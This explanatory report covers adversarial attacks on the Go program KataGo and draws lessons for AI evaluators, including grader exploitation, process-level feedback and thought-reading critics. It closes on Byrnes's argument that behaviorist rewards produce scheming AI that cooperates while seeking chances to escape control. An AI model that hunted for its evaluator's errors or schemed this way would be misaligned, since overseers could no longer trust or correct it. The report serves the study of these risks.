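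Amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat can defeat this adversary, so it must be winning against KataGo through a specific weakness rather than by being better at Go. Humans can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

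### A ring of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it first, but it plays elsewhere. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur would save the ring this way virtually every time. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

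The search doesn't expose the error earlier because the same network scores the position at the end of every line, even when KataGo examines thousands of them. If the network wrongly scores the ring as safe, it will overrate almost every position the search reaches, since the ring is still on the board in almost all of them.

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between positions. Suppose each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two positions have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an error with standard deviation

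σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging 1,000 scores reduces the error to about 3% of σ. If ρ is 0.5, the error never falls below 71% of σ, however large n is. Among positions that contain the same misjudged ring, ρ is probably close to 1. The chess examples showed that minimax has the same problem when similar positions share errors.

The error disappears once the search reaches a position where the adversary has captured the ring, because the network no longer has to evaluate whether the ring is safe. But the search may rarely get that far, since a network that rates the ring as safe will tend to give a low prior to the moves that attack it, which seem to achieve nothing.

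Suppose the adversary needs three more moves to capture the ring, and the search gives each move 2% of the visits to the position before it. Even if KataGo ignores the threat throughout, only 0.02³ of all visits, or eight in a million, reach the capture. A search of 4,096 visits will almost certainly miss it, while one of 10 million will reach it about 80 times. Those visits return very low values for KataGo, so the search then visits that line more often. Real captures can take many more moves, so the search needed could be far larger.

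This would explain why extra search helps, but only slowly. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about Tseng and colleagues' experiments, the writer Gwern guessed that a similar mechanism was behind some later attacks. Nobody in that discussion had traced where the search goes wrong.

### Misleading positions two stones away

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for errors by adding one or two stones to positions from recorded games, without training an opponent. The added stones should make no difference, and were usually inside territory one player already controlled. They called a stone meaningless if adding it changed the chance of winning no more than a pass would.

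A stronger program, the examiner, checked that the altered position was worth about the same as the original. Because the examiner might share the victim's weaknesses, Lan and colleagues gave the examiner the best move from the original position as a hint. An attack succeeded if the victim played well in the original position but made a much worse move in the altered one.

With two added stones, the attack succeeded in over 90% of games against networks without search. Against KataGo with 50 simulations per move, it succeeded in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Amateur players reviewed the examples and agreed in 90% of cases that the move was obviously inferior. In one example, KataGo saved four of its own stones instead of continuing to try to capture a large white group. The right move had such a low prior probability that 50 simulations weren't enough to discover its value.

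These rates are for whole games, and an attack on a game succeeds if it finds just one misleading position. If a game offers 200 positions and each allows 1,000 pairs of meaningless stones, the attacker has 200,000 altered positions to try. With an error rate of one in 230,000, the attack would succeed in 58% of games. So the network could be right about almost every position, but the result shows that a directed search can easily find the exceptions.

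Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in these positions they include a seemingly poor move attributed to KataGo itself. An attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win. Their own adversary could only play legal moves and wait for KataGo to make a mistake.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

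In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring already under attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this test on later versions and tried two more defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained a new program from scratch.

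The table gives the main results. The last column compares the compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
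| Same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

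The gift attack was the only one that didn't involve a ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

After nine rounds of training, the final defender beat all the adversaries it had trained against when it used at least a modest search. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from a checkpoint that predated the ring attack, and it found another version of that attack. The new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder without eliminating them. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo that Wang and colleagues had attacked won 66% of its games against the final defender.

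The defence may have needed many more rounds. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender to resist them, which limited how many attacks Tseng and colleagues could include. They suggest generating attacks with less compute, training against a varied population of opponents, and using defenders that keep learning while under attack. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo took more compute to attack after its first adversarial training, and they think that much more of this training might make an attack impractical.

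These experiments also show that a test against a known attack can be misleading. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary, so anyone who tested only against that adversary would have thought the problem was solved.

### Is the architecture or the training data to blame?

Each layer of a convolutional network computes its output at a point from nearby points, so information about distant stones has to travel through many layers. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in a 2023 comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* that the network learns to judge groups by passing liberty counts from stone to stone. This could work well on an open chain, but on a ring the count could come back around and include the same liberties again.

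Wu estimated that such a shortcut would be right in over 99.9% of cases, because notable ring fights occur only every few years in top professional play. Training would then do little to push the network toward a better method. He was more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main cause.

Tseng and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation with their vision transformer, in which every part of the board can directly influence every other part. They trained it only through self-play, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. Gwern, who had also suspected convolution,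 conceded the point in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*.

Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that threatens its rings, and so never learn that they are vulnerable.

A later experiment complicates that explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both then played the original ring adversary 720 times, from 24 openings in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the mixed one 24%.

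The convolutional network had the weakness without any self-play, so self-play isn't necessary either. Both networks learned from the same games, which suggests that architecture affects how often the weakness appears. But Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against an adversary trained against KataGo, not one trained against the mixed network itself. KataGo's own defences also looked good until someone trained a new adversary against them.

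Scarce data is the explanation that best fits all these results, since rings under attack are rare in both human games and self-play. However, the nine-round defender played 18% of its training games against adversaries that used rings, and it still lost to new versions of the attack. Its training games apparently didn't include enough different kinds of rings for it to learn a rule that covers them all.

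### An opponent and the program's own search

An outside opponent can learn from each game which positions the evaluator gets wrong and steer the next game towards them. A program's own search isn't directed at these errors. It reaches one only if it happens to examine a line containing it, and the error does harm only if it makes a bad move look best.

This may happen very rarely in ordinary play. Go players, many of them professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Search also makes KataGo stronger against normal opponents. So a 72% loss rate against a trained adversary doesn't measure how often KataGo's search misleads it in other games.

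The two kinds of exploitation can work together. The adversary creates an opportunity for KataGo to build a ring but can't force it to. KataGo's search then picks the moves that complete the ring because its network overrates the resulting positions.

A program can find some of its errors without an opponent by searching for longer. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition of a large collection of analysed openings on the 9x9 board, about 70% bigger than the previous one. Most lines that had looked like draws still did, but longer analysis changed the scores of some variations a great deal. It can't reveal an error that affects every line it examines, however.

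For language models, best-of-n sampling is closer to a program's own search. The model stays fixed, so an overrated answer appears among the samples only as often as the model already writes one. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model is closer to victim-play, because each update makes the model more likely to write the kinds of answers the reward model has just overrated.

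## Why might judging how a plan was found protect the judge?

The adversary that beat KataGo specialized in reaching positions that KataGo's network misjudges. A planner that searches for whatever its judge scores highest has a similar incentive to find plans the judge overrates, even if nobody intended them to compete. Some AI safety researchers have therefore argued that a judge should consider how a planner arrives at its plans.

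Suppose a town uses a program to score draft bus timetables. The score should reflect how late passengers will be, but the program checks lateness at only four of the route's 20 stops. Ruth, a planner, rides the route and finds that buses lose most of their time at a level crossing and on a market street, so she adds three minutes to the schedule at each. Oscar reads the program's code, sees which four stops count, and adds minutes before them until the score stops rising. The crossing and the market street both happen to be just before a stop that counts, and Ruth and Oscar hand in the same timetable.

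An outcome evaluator judges only the timetable, so it must give both copies the same score. The scores should match because a plan's true value doesn't depend on how it was found. Passengers will wait equally long whichever copy the town adopts.

A plan's history is still useful evidence while the judge is unsure how good the plan is. Suppose 90% of high-scoring timetables found Ruth's way work well in practice, compared with 30% of those found Oscar's way, and each method produces half of all high-scoring timetables. A judge that knows only the score should estimate a 60% chance that a timetable will work well. With Ruth's notes, it can raise that estimate to 90%, and with Oscar's, it can lower it to 30%. If it reads both sets of notes, it should apply Ruth's evidence to Oscar's copy too, since the copies are identical.

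Knowing how a plan was found also helps predict the next plan. On another route, Oscar will again add minutes wherever the program checks, but the buses there may lose time somewhere else. A process evaluator can tell Ruth's method from Oscar's if both kept honest notes, and the town can then decide whose method to use.

### An agent that gains from its judge's mistakes

The best-known argument against building planners like Oscar comes from Alex Turner. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, which he wrote with Garrett Baker in 2022, describes an AI system in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, scores them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the actor's only aim is a high score.

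Turner objects that such an actor cares about scores rather than diamonds, and making diamonds is just one way to get a high score. If another plan would fool the grader into giving an enormous score, the actor has a strong incentive to find that plan.

He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The boy might come to care about working hard, or about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first he would behave the same either way. Then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve the teacher. As he grows far more intelligent, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, and eventually discovers that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard, combined with a tilt of the head, would earn a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who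 cares about hard work has no reason to look for such flaws.

So the parts of an actor–grader system work against each other. The actor searches for the grader's mistakes, and the designers have to harden the grader against a search they built themselves. Turner quotes a comparison to a toaster that contains a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast. The conflict gets worse as the actor improves. If Oscar were a better analyst, he'd find more of the scoring program's flaws.

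Turner doubts that the designers could just build a better grader. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He thinks the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than producing it fails when the planner knows how the checking works and designs its plan around it. He also doesn't expect a simpler goal to help much, because a grader for planting flowers must handle the same range of plans as a grader for human happiness, including plans that mainly manipulate the grader.

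Turner also doubts two milder forms of selection. An agent could pick at random among all plans above a certain score, but many of those plans may fool the grader. Or it could quantilise, which means picking at random from, say, the top 1% of some distribution of plans. Someone would then have to supply a distribution whose top 1% consists mostly of good plans, and he doesn't see where it would come from.

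The argument applies only to agents motivated by the score. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but isn't looking for the plan that would make it respond most strongly. Turner also exempts training with scores, since a reward can shape a system's habits without becoming the system's goal. This exemption is only limited reassurance, because training can exploit an evaluator without any motive to do so, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Approval of single steps during training, which *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* discusses and which is now also called MONA, is a separate proposal.

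### Choosing what to think about next

Turner's alternative is an agent that itself values diamonds and never searches through all plans for the highest score. By a value he means an influence on decisions, such as a tendency to favour plans that lead to diamonds, usually made up of many smaller influences. The agent's values affect both which plans it works out and which it carries out.

In the story, the boy who cares about hard work meets friends who are discussing a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he'll daydream about the game during maths, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He has made a decision about his own future thoughts because he wants to work hard.

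Turner gives a rough sketch of how a diamond-making agent might plan along these lines:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing, and predict its consequences.
2. Think of five possible changes to the current plan.
3. Predict the consequences of each, and adopt a change if it leads to more diamonds.
4. Repeat until no change helps, then carry out the plan, which may itself involve a different kind of search.

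He says this leaves a lot out, but it does show that the agent still relies on an evaluator, because the third step keeps changes that score higher. After 200 rounds of five changes each, the agent has looked at 1,000 candidates. In the earlier example with rare errors, a pool of that size was more likely than not to contain a badly overrated candidate, so looking at five changes at a time isn't much of a safeguard.

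The protection has to come from the agent predicting where its own thinking will lead. Suppose the agent could imagine, in full detail, a malicious superintelligence that argues for some plan so persuasively that the agent would be fooled into rating the plan as wonderful. Before it starts imagining this, the agent can predict that being fooled would lead to fewer diamonds. Turner's agent therefore gives thinking the plan through a score of −1, even though it would give the plan itself the highest possible score, and turns to something else.

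### An evaluator that rates its own search

Vivek Hebbar, another AI safety researcher, put this idea more generally in a comment on Turner's argument. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent's loyalty is to some ideal standard. Its evaluator is only an attempt to approximate that standard.
2. "Search widely for whatever I score highest" is itself a plan, so the evaluator can score it.
3. The evaluator has information about its own workings, and from this it infers that some plans must score very high while being bad by the ideal standard.
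4. A wide search would tend to find those plans.
5. The evaluator therefore gives the wide search a low score, and the agent doesn't carry it out.

The same reasoning explains how an agent could want to improve its evaluator. If the current evaluator predicts that a replacement would be closer to the ideal standard, it gives the plan to switch a high score.

The earlier example, in which one candidate in 1,000 has a true value of −5 but a score of 10, shows how this could work. The table compares what two evaluators would expect from the top scorer in a pool of a given size. One evaluator takes its scores at face value, and the other knows how often and how badly its scores are wrong.

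| Number of candidates searched | Expected value if the evaluator trusts its scores | Expected value if it allows for its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The trusting evaluator recommends the widest search available, while the evaluator that allows for its own errors recommends searching about 40 candidates. The second evaluator can make this recommendation without knowing which candidates it overrates.

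However, Hebbar's argument works only if the evaluator can score the search itself. The town's program accepts only timetables, so it can't score the proposal "add minutes until the program's score stops rising". Chess evaluators and KataGo's network likewise accept only board positions.

The evaluator also has to know roughly how often it errs. If it overrated one candidate in 1,000 but believed the rate was one in a million, it would recommend searching roughly 20,000 candidates, and that search would almost certainly end with an overrated one. A better estimate might come from looking at past mistakes. The commenter whom Hebbar was answering mentioned having done things they later regretted and having watched other people fall for propaganda. Another participant suggested comparing foresight ("How good do I think this plan is?") with hindsight ("How good was it, really?").

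Both methods count only the errors that people have already found. Rare errors may not have occurred yet, and a later review may miss the same errors as the original evaluation. For example, if the town reviews each timetable by measuring lateness at the same four stops, the review will always confirm the program's scores.

The commenter also worried that people don't know what their ideal standard is, so it's unclear what their judgement is supposed to approximate. Turner doubts that people have any such standard beyond the many small influences that make up their values. But Hebbar's argument may not need an ideal standard. It could work with hindsight instead, as long as the agent can predict that it would come to regret the results of a wide search.

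Finally, the evaluator's verdict has to control the search. It doesn't in best-of-n sampling, because the programmer sets n. Even if the evaluator could predict that searching through 10,000 answers would go badly, the search would go ahead.

Giving the evaluator control creates a smaller version of the original problem, because the agent now chooses search methods by their scores. With only the four options in the table, the agent has few chances to make a mistake. If it can invent thousands of elaborate methods, it may well find one whose safety it overrates, such as a very wide search with a filter that only seems reliable. The argument works best when the evaluator has a few simple methods to compare and a good record of how each has turned out.

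### Where do the candidates come from?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Turner had identified a real problem but disagreed that the answer was to abandon graders. Any AI system that achieves difficult things has to select its plans strongly by some criterion. If that criterion differs slightly from what people want, strong selection will bring out the difference, whether the criterion belongs to a grader or is part of the agent's own values.

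Shah replies that even if an agent considers only two or three plans, somebody still has to ask where those plans came from. Suppose an agent considers five. If the process that suggests them ignores the evaluator, and one plan in 1,000 is overrated, the chance that at least one of the five is overrated is 0.5%. If that process has learned to suggest plans that score well, and half of its suggestions are overrated, the chance is 97%. Oscar could read the code, think for an afternoon and submit a single draft, and a process evaluator that only counted his drafts would find nothing wrong.

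Shah also pointed out that a directly instilled value can be wrong. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult work for its own sake and takes increasingly hard courses as his grades fall. Someone training an AI system to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for a picture of diamonds and so teach it to value pictures. Or the system might come to value pretty, transparent rocks, and later fill the universe with quartz.

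The bus town could have this problem with a third planner, Mina, who has never seen the scoring program. For years, her managers have timed buses at the same four stops and praised her when they arrived on time, and she now sincerely cares about punctuality at those stops. She hands in the same padded timetable as Ruth and Oscar. Her notes contain no attempt to fool anyone, so a process evaluator that checks for such attempts will pass her. To catch the problem, it would have to detect that her goal isn't quite what matters to passengers.

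Turner replied that values don't need to be perfect. A person's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small influences, and deleting one won't make the person indifferent to sweets. Two pupils who care about school will probably both do well, though one may care a little more about grades and the other about learning. A grader is different because the actor looks for its errors, so one large error on one plan can decide the result. A flaw in a value does harm only in situations the agent happens to meet, and the agent has no reason to seek them out.

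This didn't persuade Shah. He agreed that a value can survive the loss of a small piece, but worried about values that point at the wrong thing, since they then direct the whole search. He also thought Turner's standard for graders was too strict, because a grader with errors can still be good enough if this particular actor can't exploit them.

Their disagreement is clearest in a case Shah made up. An AI system that values diamonds runs a vast fleet of diamond factories, and it thinks of a process that saves energy but leaves impurities in the stones. At that scale even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth a lot, so the system has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Shah says that by searching for efficiency, the system is now probing for errors in its own concept of a diamond, and that it must harden the concept much as a designer hardens a grader. Turner still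 sees a difference, because this system wants to avoid such errors, while an actor that aims at scores wants to find them.

But the system can only try to avoid mistakes by its own standard. If that standard already differs from what people meant, the system will keep finding plans that meet it but that people would reject. Steven Byrnes, who has proposed evaluators that assess an AI system's thoughts as they occur, similarly objected that Turner's design appears free of conflict only because its description leaves out the programmer.

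Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner's drafts, defended the distinction by supposing that training gives the agent exactly the motive its designers chose. An agent that aims at scores would still want to manipulate its judge, while one that aims at diamonds wouldn't. Shah answered that if everything had gone to plan, the judge would be correct too and would have no errors to exploit. Foster had assumed a correct motive but a flawed judge.

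Foster's comparison seems the more useful of the two if the judge is known to be flawed, as every evaluator so far in this report has been. It favours Ruth over Oscar but doesn't settle whether the town should prefer Oscar or Mina, which may be the choice the town faces if nobody can reliably instil the right goal. The better choice would depend on how far Mina's goal is from the passengers' interests and on how many of the program's flaws Oscar can find. Turner accepted part of this in the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, writing that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks, and that an agent with bad values would still be deadly.

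Shah thought Turner was picturing a grader that sees only finished plans. He gave the example of a plan to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond. A judge can hardly tell from the plan alone whether the result will be harmless, but whatever produced the plan probably knows what the sequence is for. Shah agreed that an agent which evaluates its own plans has an advantage because it already has that information. He proposed giving the judge the same information, meaning all the reasoning behind the plan and perhaps even the system's whole training history. Turner regards more elaborate graders as a step in the wrong direction, though he and Shah would both distrust a judge that sees only the finished plan.

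### Feedback on a way of thinking

A judge that can see the reasoning behind a plan could give feedback on the reasoning itself. In *Pointing at Normativity*, a series of posts he began in 2020, Abram Demski asks how an AI system could learn to behave correctly when every source of instruction is fallible. One of his requirements is process-level feedback, which lets a trainer tell the system that a pattern of thought is good or bad without having to justify the verdict by the pattern's consequences.

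The town could apply this immediately and tell its planners not to choose stops by reading the program's code. It wouldn't first have to show that Oscar's timetable will make anyone late, which it couldn't do anyway because Ruth's timetable is the same. The rule distinguishes their methods, which no measurement of results could do.

Demski wants this kind of feedback mainly because results can't correct certain mistakes. Suppose an AI system learns to write timetables from 500 examples with the program's scores attached. It might conclude that a good timetable gets passengers to their stops on time, or that a good timetable gets buses to four particular stops on time. If these two ideas disagree about ten of the examples, the second will match the program's score in all ten. With 5,000 examples, there would be about 100 such disagreements, and the second idea would match the score in those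 too. More data of the same kind only strengthens the evidence for the wrong conclusion, because that conclusion predicts the scores better.

In Demski's first example, a system learns from rewards. The most accurate account of where rewards come from will mention the physical device that delivers them, so the system may come to value control of that device. In the second, a system learns from human approval and may conclude that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, in which case manipulating the feedback isn't wrong. No amount of reward or approval can refute either conclusion. A trainer could reject them only by giving feedback on the reasoning itself. In a later post, Demski calls such feedback necessary for safety. It isn't sufficient, because trainers also have to recognise the bad reasoning and object to it.

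He also asks for whole-process feedback, which judges a thought by everything that led to it. Suppose Oscar reads the code, writes down the four stops, labels them "priority stops" and passes the list to a colleague. The colleague studies the traffic near each one and writes a timetable with a sensible reason for every added minute. An evaluator that checks only the colleague's steps will find nothing wrong. To find the fault, it has to trace the list back to Oscar and then examine why he was reading the code.

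### Who judges the judge?

The obvious way to provide process-level feedback is to add a separate overseer, but this leaves the overseer's own reasoning unchecked. The town could hire an inspector to read the planners' notes, but she makes mistakes too. She might trust any notes that mention a passenger survey, and after a few rounds of hiring and firing, all the surviving planners would mention one. If the town hired a second inspector to check her reasoning, it would have the same problem with his.

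Demski makes the same point about AI systems. Suppose one level produces plans and a level above it learns to judge how they were produced. Because the upper level is learned too, it may contain errors, or even goals of its own, and it receives no feedback. If another level is added above it, that new top level has the same problem. He would prefer a single system that can accept feedback about every part of its reasoning, including the part that handles feedback.

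One reader thought a few people working part-time could probably build, within a few years, a system that keeps a log of its thoughts. One component would read the log and modify the system accordingly, sometimes modifying itself. Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take years to overcome. He said the difficulty lay in formulating such a system precisely and doing so while meeting his other requirements.

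The standard theory of learning from evidence handles feedback on hypotheses badly. Suppose a system gives 40% of its confidence to Ruth's method, 30% to reading the program's code, 20% to probing the program with trial timetables, and 10% to other methods. A trainer rules out reading the code. The usual calculation removes that 30% and scales up the rest, so Ruth's method rises to 57%. But probing the program also rises, from 20% to 29%, although it has the same fault as reading the code. Demski notes that even in Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of learning that considers every possible program, ruling out one bad program makes similar programs more probable.

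The trainer wants the system to learn that probing is also bad. To learn this, the system needs ideas about what makes a method bad. Those ideas can be wrong, so they need feedback too, and putting them on a separate level brings back the problem of an inspector that nobody judges.

In the recursive version, the hypotheses judge one another and themselves. Demski explains why this is hard to formalise. How much the system should trust a hypothesis depends on the judgements of the hypotheses it trusts, which may include that same hypothesis. A new observation first raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. Their judgements then count for more, so the hypotheses they approve of gain weight and those they disapprove of lose it, which changes the verdicts again. These extra adjustments seem to break Bayes' rule, under which an observation changes the relative weight of two hypotheses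 only through how well each predicted it. There may also be no unique answer. If two hypotheses each approve of themselves and disapprove of the other, the system could settle on either, depending on which had more weight at the start.

Demski tried to build a recursive system out of quantilisers. A quantiliser needs a way to value options, a distribution of options that are probably safe, and a fraction that sets how selective it is. He let other quantilisers choose all three, let further quantilisers choose the settings of those, and so on. He then looked for a population of these components that stays the same when the process runs again. In principle, a trainer could give feedback at any level. But he found that a malicious component in the starting population could pick innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear. By the time the population settled, later feedback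 would have no malicious component to remove.

A 2021 review of the agenda by Jérémy, written with the agreement of Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, considers three ways of stopping the regress and finds none satisfactory. The system could learn what people really mean by their feedback, but it would have to learn that from more feedback, which raises the same problem. It could use one general principle at every level, such as a preference for simple explanations, but something still has to judge whether it's applying the principle well. Or it could examine itself, but the result would depend heavily on where it starts, and two such systems may reach different conclusions. The review accepts that a research agenda doesn't need to have solved its problems at the outset.

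Shah questions whether anyone needs to solve the whole regress. He suspects people are bad at judging reasoning about reasoning about reasoning and often overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thinks a system with a decent grasp of what it means to be helpful, one level up from ordinary feedback, would probably do well enough.

An unjudged top level also matters more when something is searching hard for its mistakes. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023), a model that helps supervise a more powerful system is more likely to be exploited if it supplies that system's training signal, and less likely if the system's goal has little to do with the helper's output.

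By that reasoning, the town's inspector is most reliable when the planners' jobs don't depend on her. If she only read a sample of notes each year and reported what she found, a planner would gain nothing by making up a survey. But the town will eventually want to dismiss someone like Oscar because of a report, and after that the remaining planners will have a reason to write notes that she will like.

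## What does an evaluator learn when it can read internal thoughts?

If the town's inspector could read the planners' thoughts instead of their notes, nobody could win her over with an invented passenger survey. She could easily tell Ruth, who thinks about passengers, from Oscar, who thinks about the scoring program. But she'd still have to learn which thoughts to approve of. If she learned by predicting the program's scores, she would notice over many routes that planners score best when they think about the four stops that count, and she'd come to prefer Oscar.

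Some designs for AI systems include an evaluator that takes the system's internal activity as input, rather than a written reasoning trace.

### An actor, a world model and a critic

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system predicts the results of an action before taking it. A common design has three learned parts:

- The actor proposes something to do.
- The world model predicts what would happen next.
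- The critic scores the proposal in the light of that prediction, so it is the evaluator.

In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade (2026) describes a simple chatbot built this way. The actor drafts a reply, and the world model predicts how the user will respond. If the critic gives the draft a high score, the chatbot sends it. Otherwise the actor tries another draft. A person then reads the sent reply and rewards it for how helpful, harmless and honest it looks.

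The critic's job is to predict that reward. If it predicted V and the reward turns out to be r, training moves its prediction for similar replies to

V + α(r − V),

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With α at 0.1, a prediction of 0.4 followed by a reward of 1 becomes 0.46.

Skade's critic receives the world model's internal activity as well as its prediction. To predict the user's response, the world model may compute whether the draft is true, whether the user will spot a mistake, and whether the user will be pleased. This activity consists of long lists of unlabeled numbers, and training makes the critic give weight to whatever activity tends to accompany high reward. Early in training, the critic may track little more than whether the user is about to say "great" or "amazing".

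Any system that plans ahead has to judge thoughts in this sense, because a plan has no results yet. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who bases much of his work on neuroscience, gives the example of walking towards a door. This is a bad plan if you expect a swarm of angry bees on the other side and a good one if you expect your best friend, even if everything outside your head is the same in both cases.

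But a critic that reads thoughts may still learn from a reward based only on the output. The person who rewards Skade's chatbot sees only the finished reply, so the critic is a process evaluator trained by outcome evaluation, much like the mind-reading inspector who learned from the program's scores.

Skade chose this chatbot because it's easy to analyse, and doesn't recommend building it. It differs from current language models, which have no separate critic and start out by learning from human writing. He thinks this early training probably accounts for much of their good behaviour. His critic learns everything from reward.

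### Byrnes's account of the brain

Byrnes hypothesizes that the human brain also contains something like an actor, a world model and a critic, though many details of his account are still unsettled.

In this account, one part of the brain generates thoughts. A thought is whatever you are currently planning, seeing, remembering or attempting, and it is made up of concepts you have learned. Other parts, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, predict what the thought means for things that matter to the body, such as pain or a sweet taste. An innate system with no understanding of the wider world then keeps or drops the thought based on these predictions.

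A thought can be about an outcome (a clean kitchen), an action (scrubbing a pan) or a plan (cleaning up before the guests arrive). Byrnes stresses that people's preferences apply to the thoughts themselves. You may like the idea of a clean kitchen and dislike the idea of an hour of scrubbing, even if both are part of the same evening. So an assessor's verdict depends on which aspects of a plan the thought includes.

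The assessors learn from signals sent by the innate system. When you first eat a certain cake, you taste it while thinking about it, and an assessor learns to predict sweetness from that thought. As a first approximation, Byrnes supposes that each signal is attributed to whatever thought is active when it arrives, which can be a mistake. If someone punches you in the back while you're remembering a television programme, the pain may be partly attributed to the thought of the programme.

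Knowledge alone does little to change the assessors. Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him intense feelings, but imagining taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. He points out that people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

Byrnes sees this separation as a partial defence against self-deception. If the part of you that thinks up plans could also decide how good they feel, you could make "the tax return can wait" feel like an excellent plan whenever you wanted to watch television, and no later experience would have to correct it. In his account, the assessors learn from signals that thinking doesn't directly control, so their assessments can differ from what you'd like to feel. He recalls crying when a boss yelled at him, though he very much didn't want to, because his assessors judged that it was time to cry.

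The defence is partial because thinking can still influence the assessors indirectly. You can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, and you can avoid experiences that would correct a comfortable belief. Byrnes counts motivated reasoning as this kind of influence. An AI system might influence its assessors more easily than a person can, because it may be able to edit them.

One observation Byrnes draws on is that, in experiments, rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. To explain this well-known finding, he conjectures that the assessor that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not about sounds.

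If he's right, limiting what an evaluator can read limits what it can learn to value. He adds that an evaluator that predicts more accurately isn't necessarily better for the whole system.

Byrnes also thinks separate assessors could be useful in AI. If one predicts how much a thought will satisfy the system's curiosity and another predicts how much it will satisfy a drive to follow norms, people could see which drive makes a plan attractive without understanding the plan. He calls this a weak imitation of real interpretability because it only answers questions chosen in advance, and he leaves open whether the answers would stay reliable in a very powerful system.

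### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes asks what motives different rewards would produce. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on the system's externally visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the research literature fits this definition, including game scores and outcome reward models.

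He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI systems that scheme, by which he means that they act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. A system that never finds a chance still counts as scheming.

A system penalised for stealing could learn to avoid stealing or to avoid getting caught, because the two penalties look the same. In a post on what it calls the behavioral selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that training selects motives through the behaviour they cause, so very different motives can fit the same training equally well.

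Byrnes goes further and argues that "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" fits the rewards better than "follow the rules" does. The system learns the rules partly by breaking them, and the people giving the rewards can't catch every violation. A system that always follows the rules therefore sometimes earns less than it could, which never happens to one that breaks them whenever it can get away with it.

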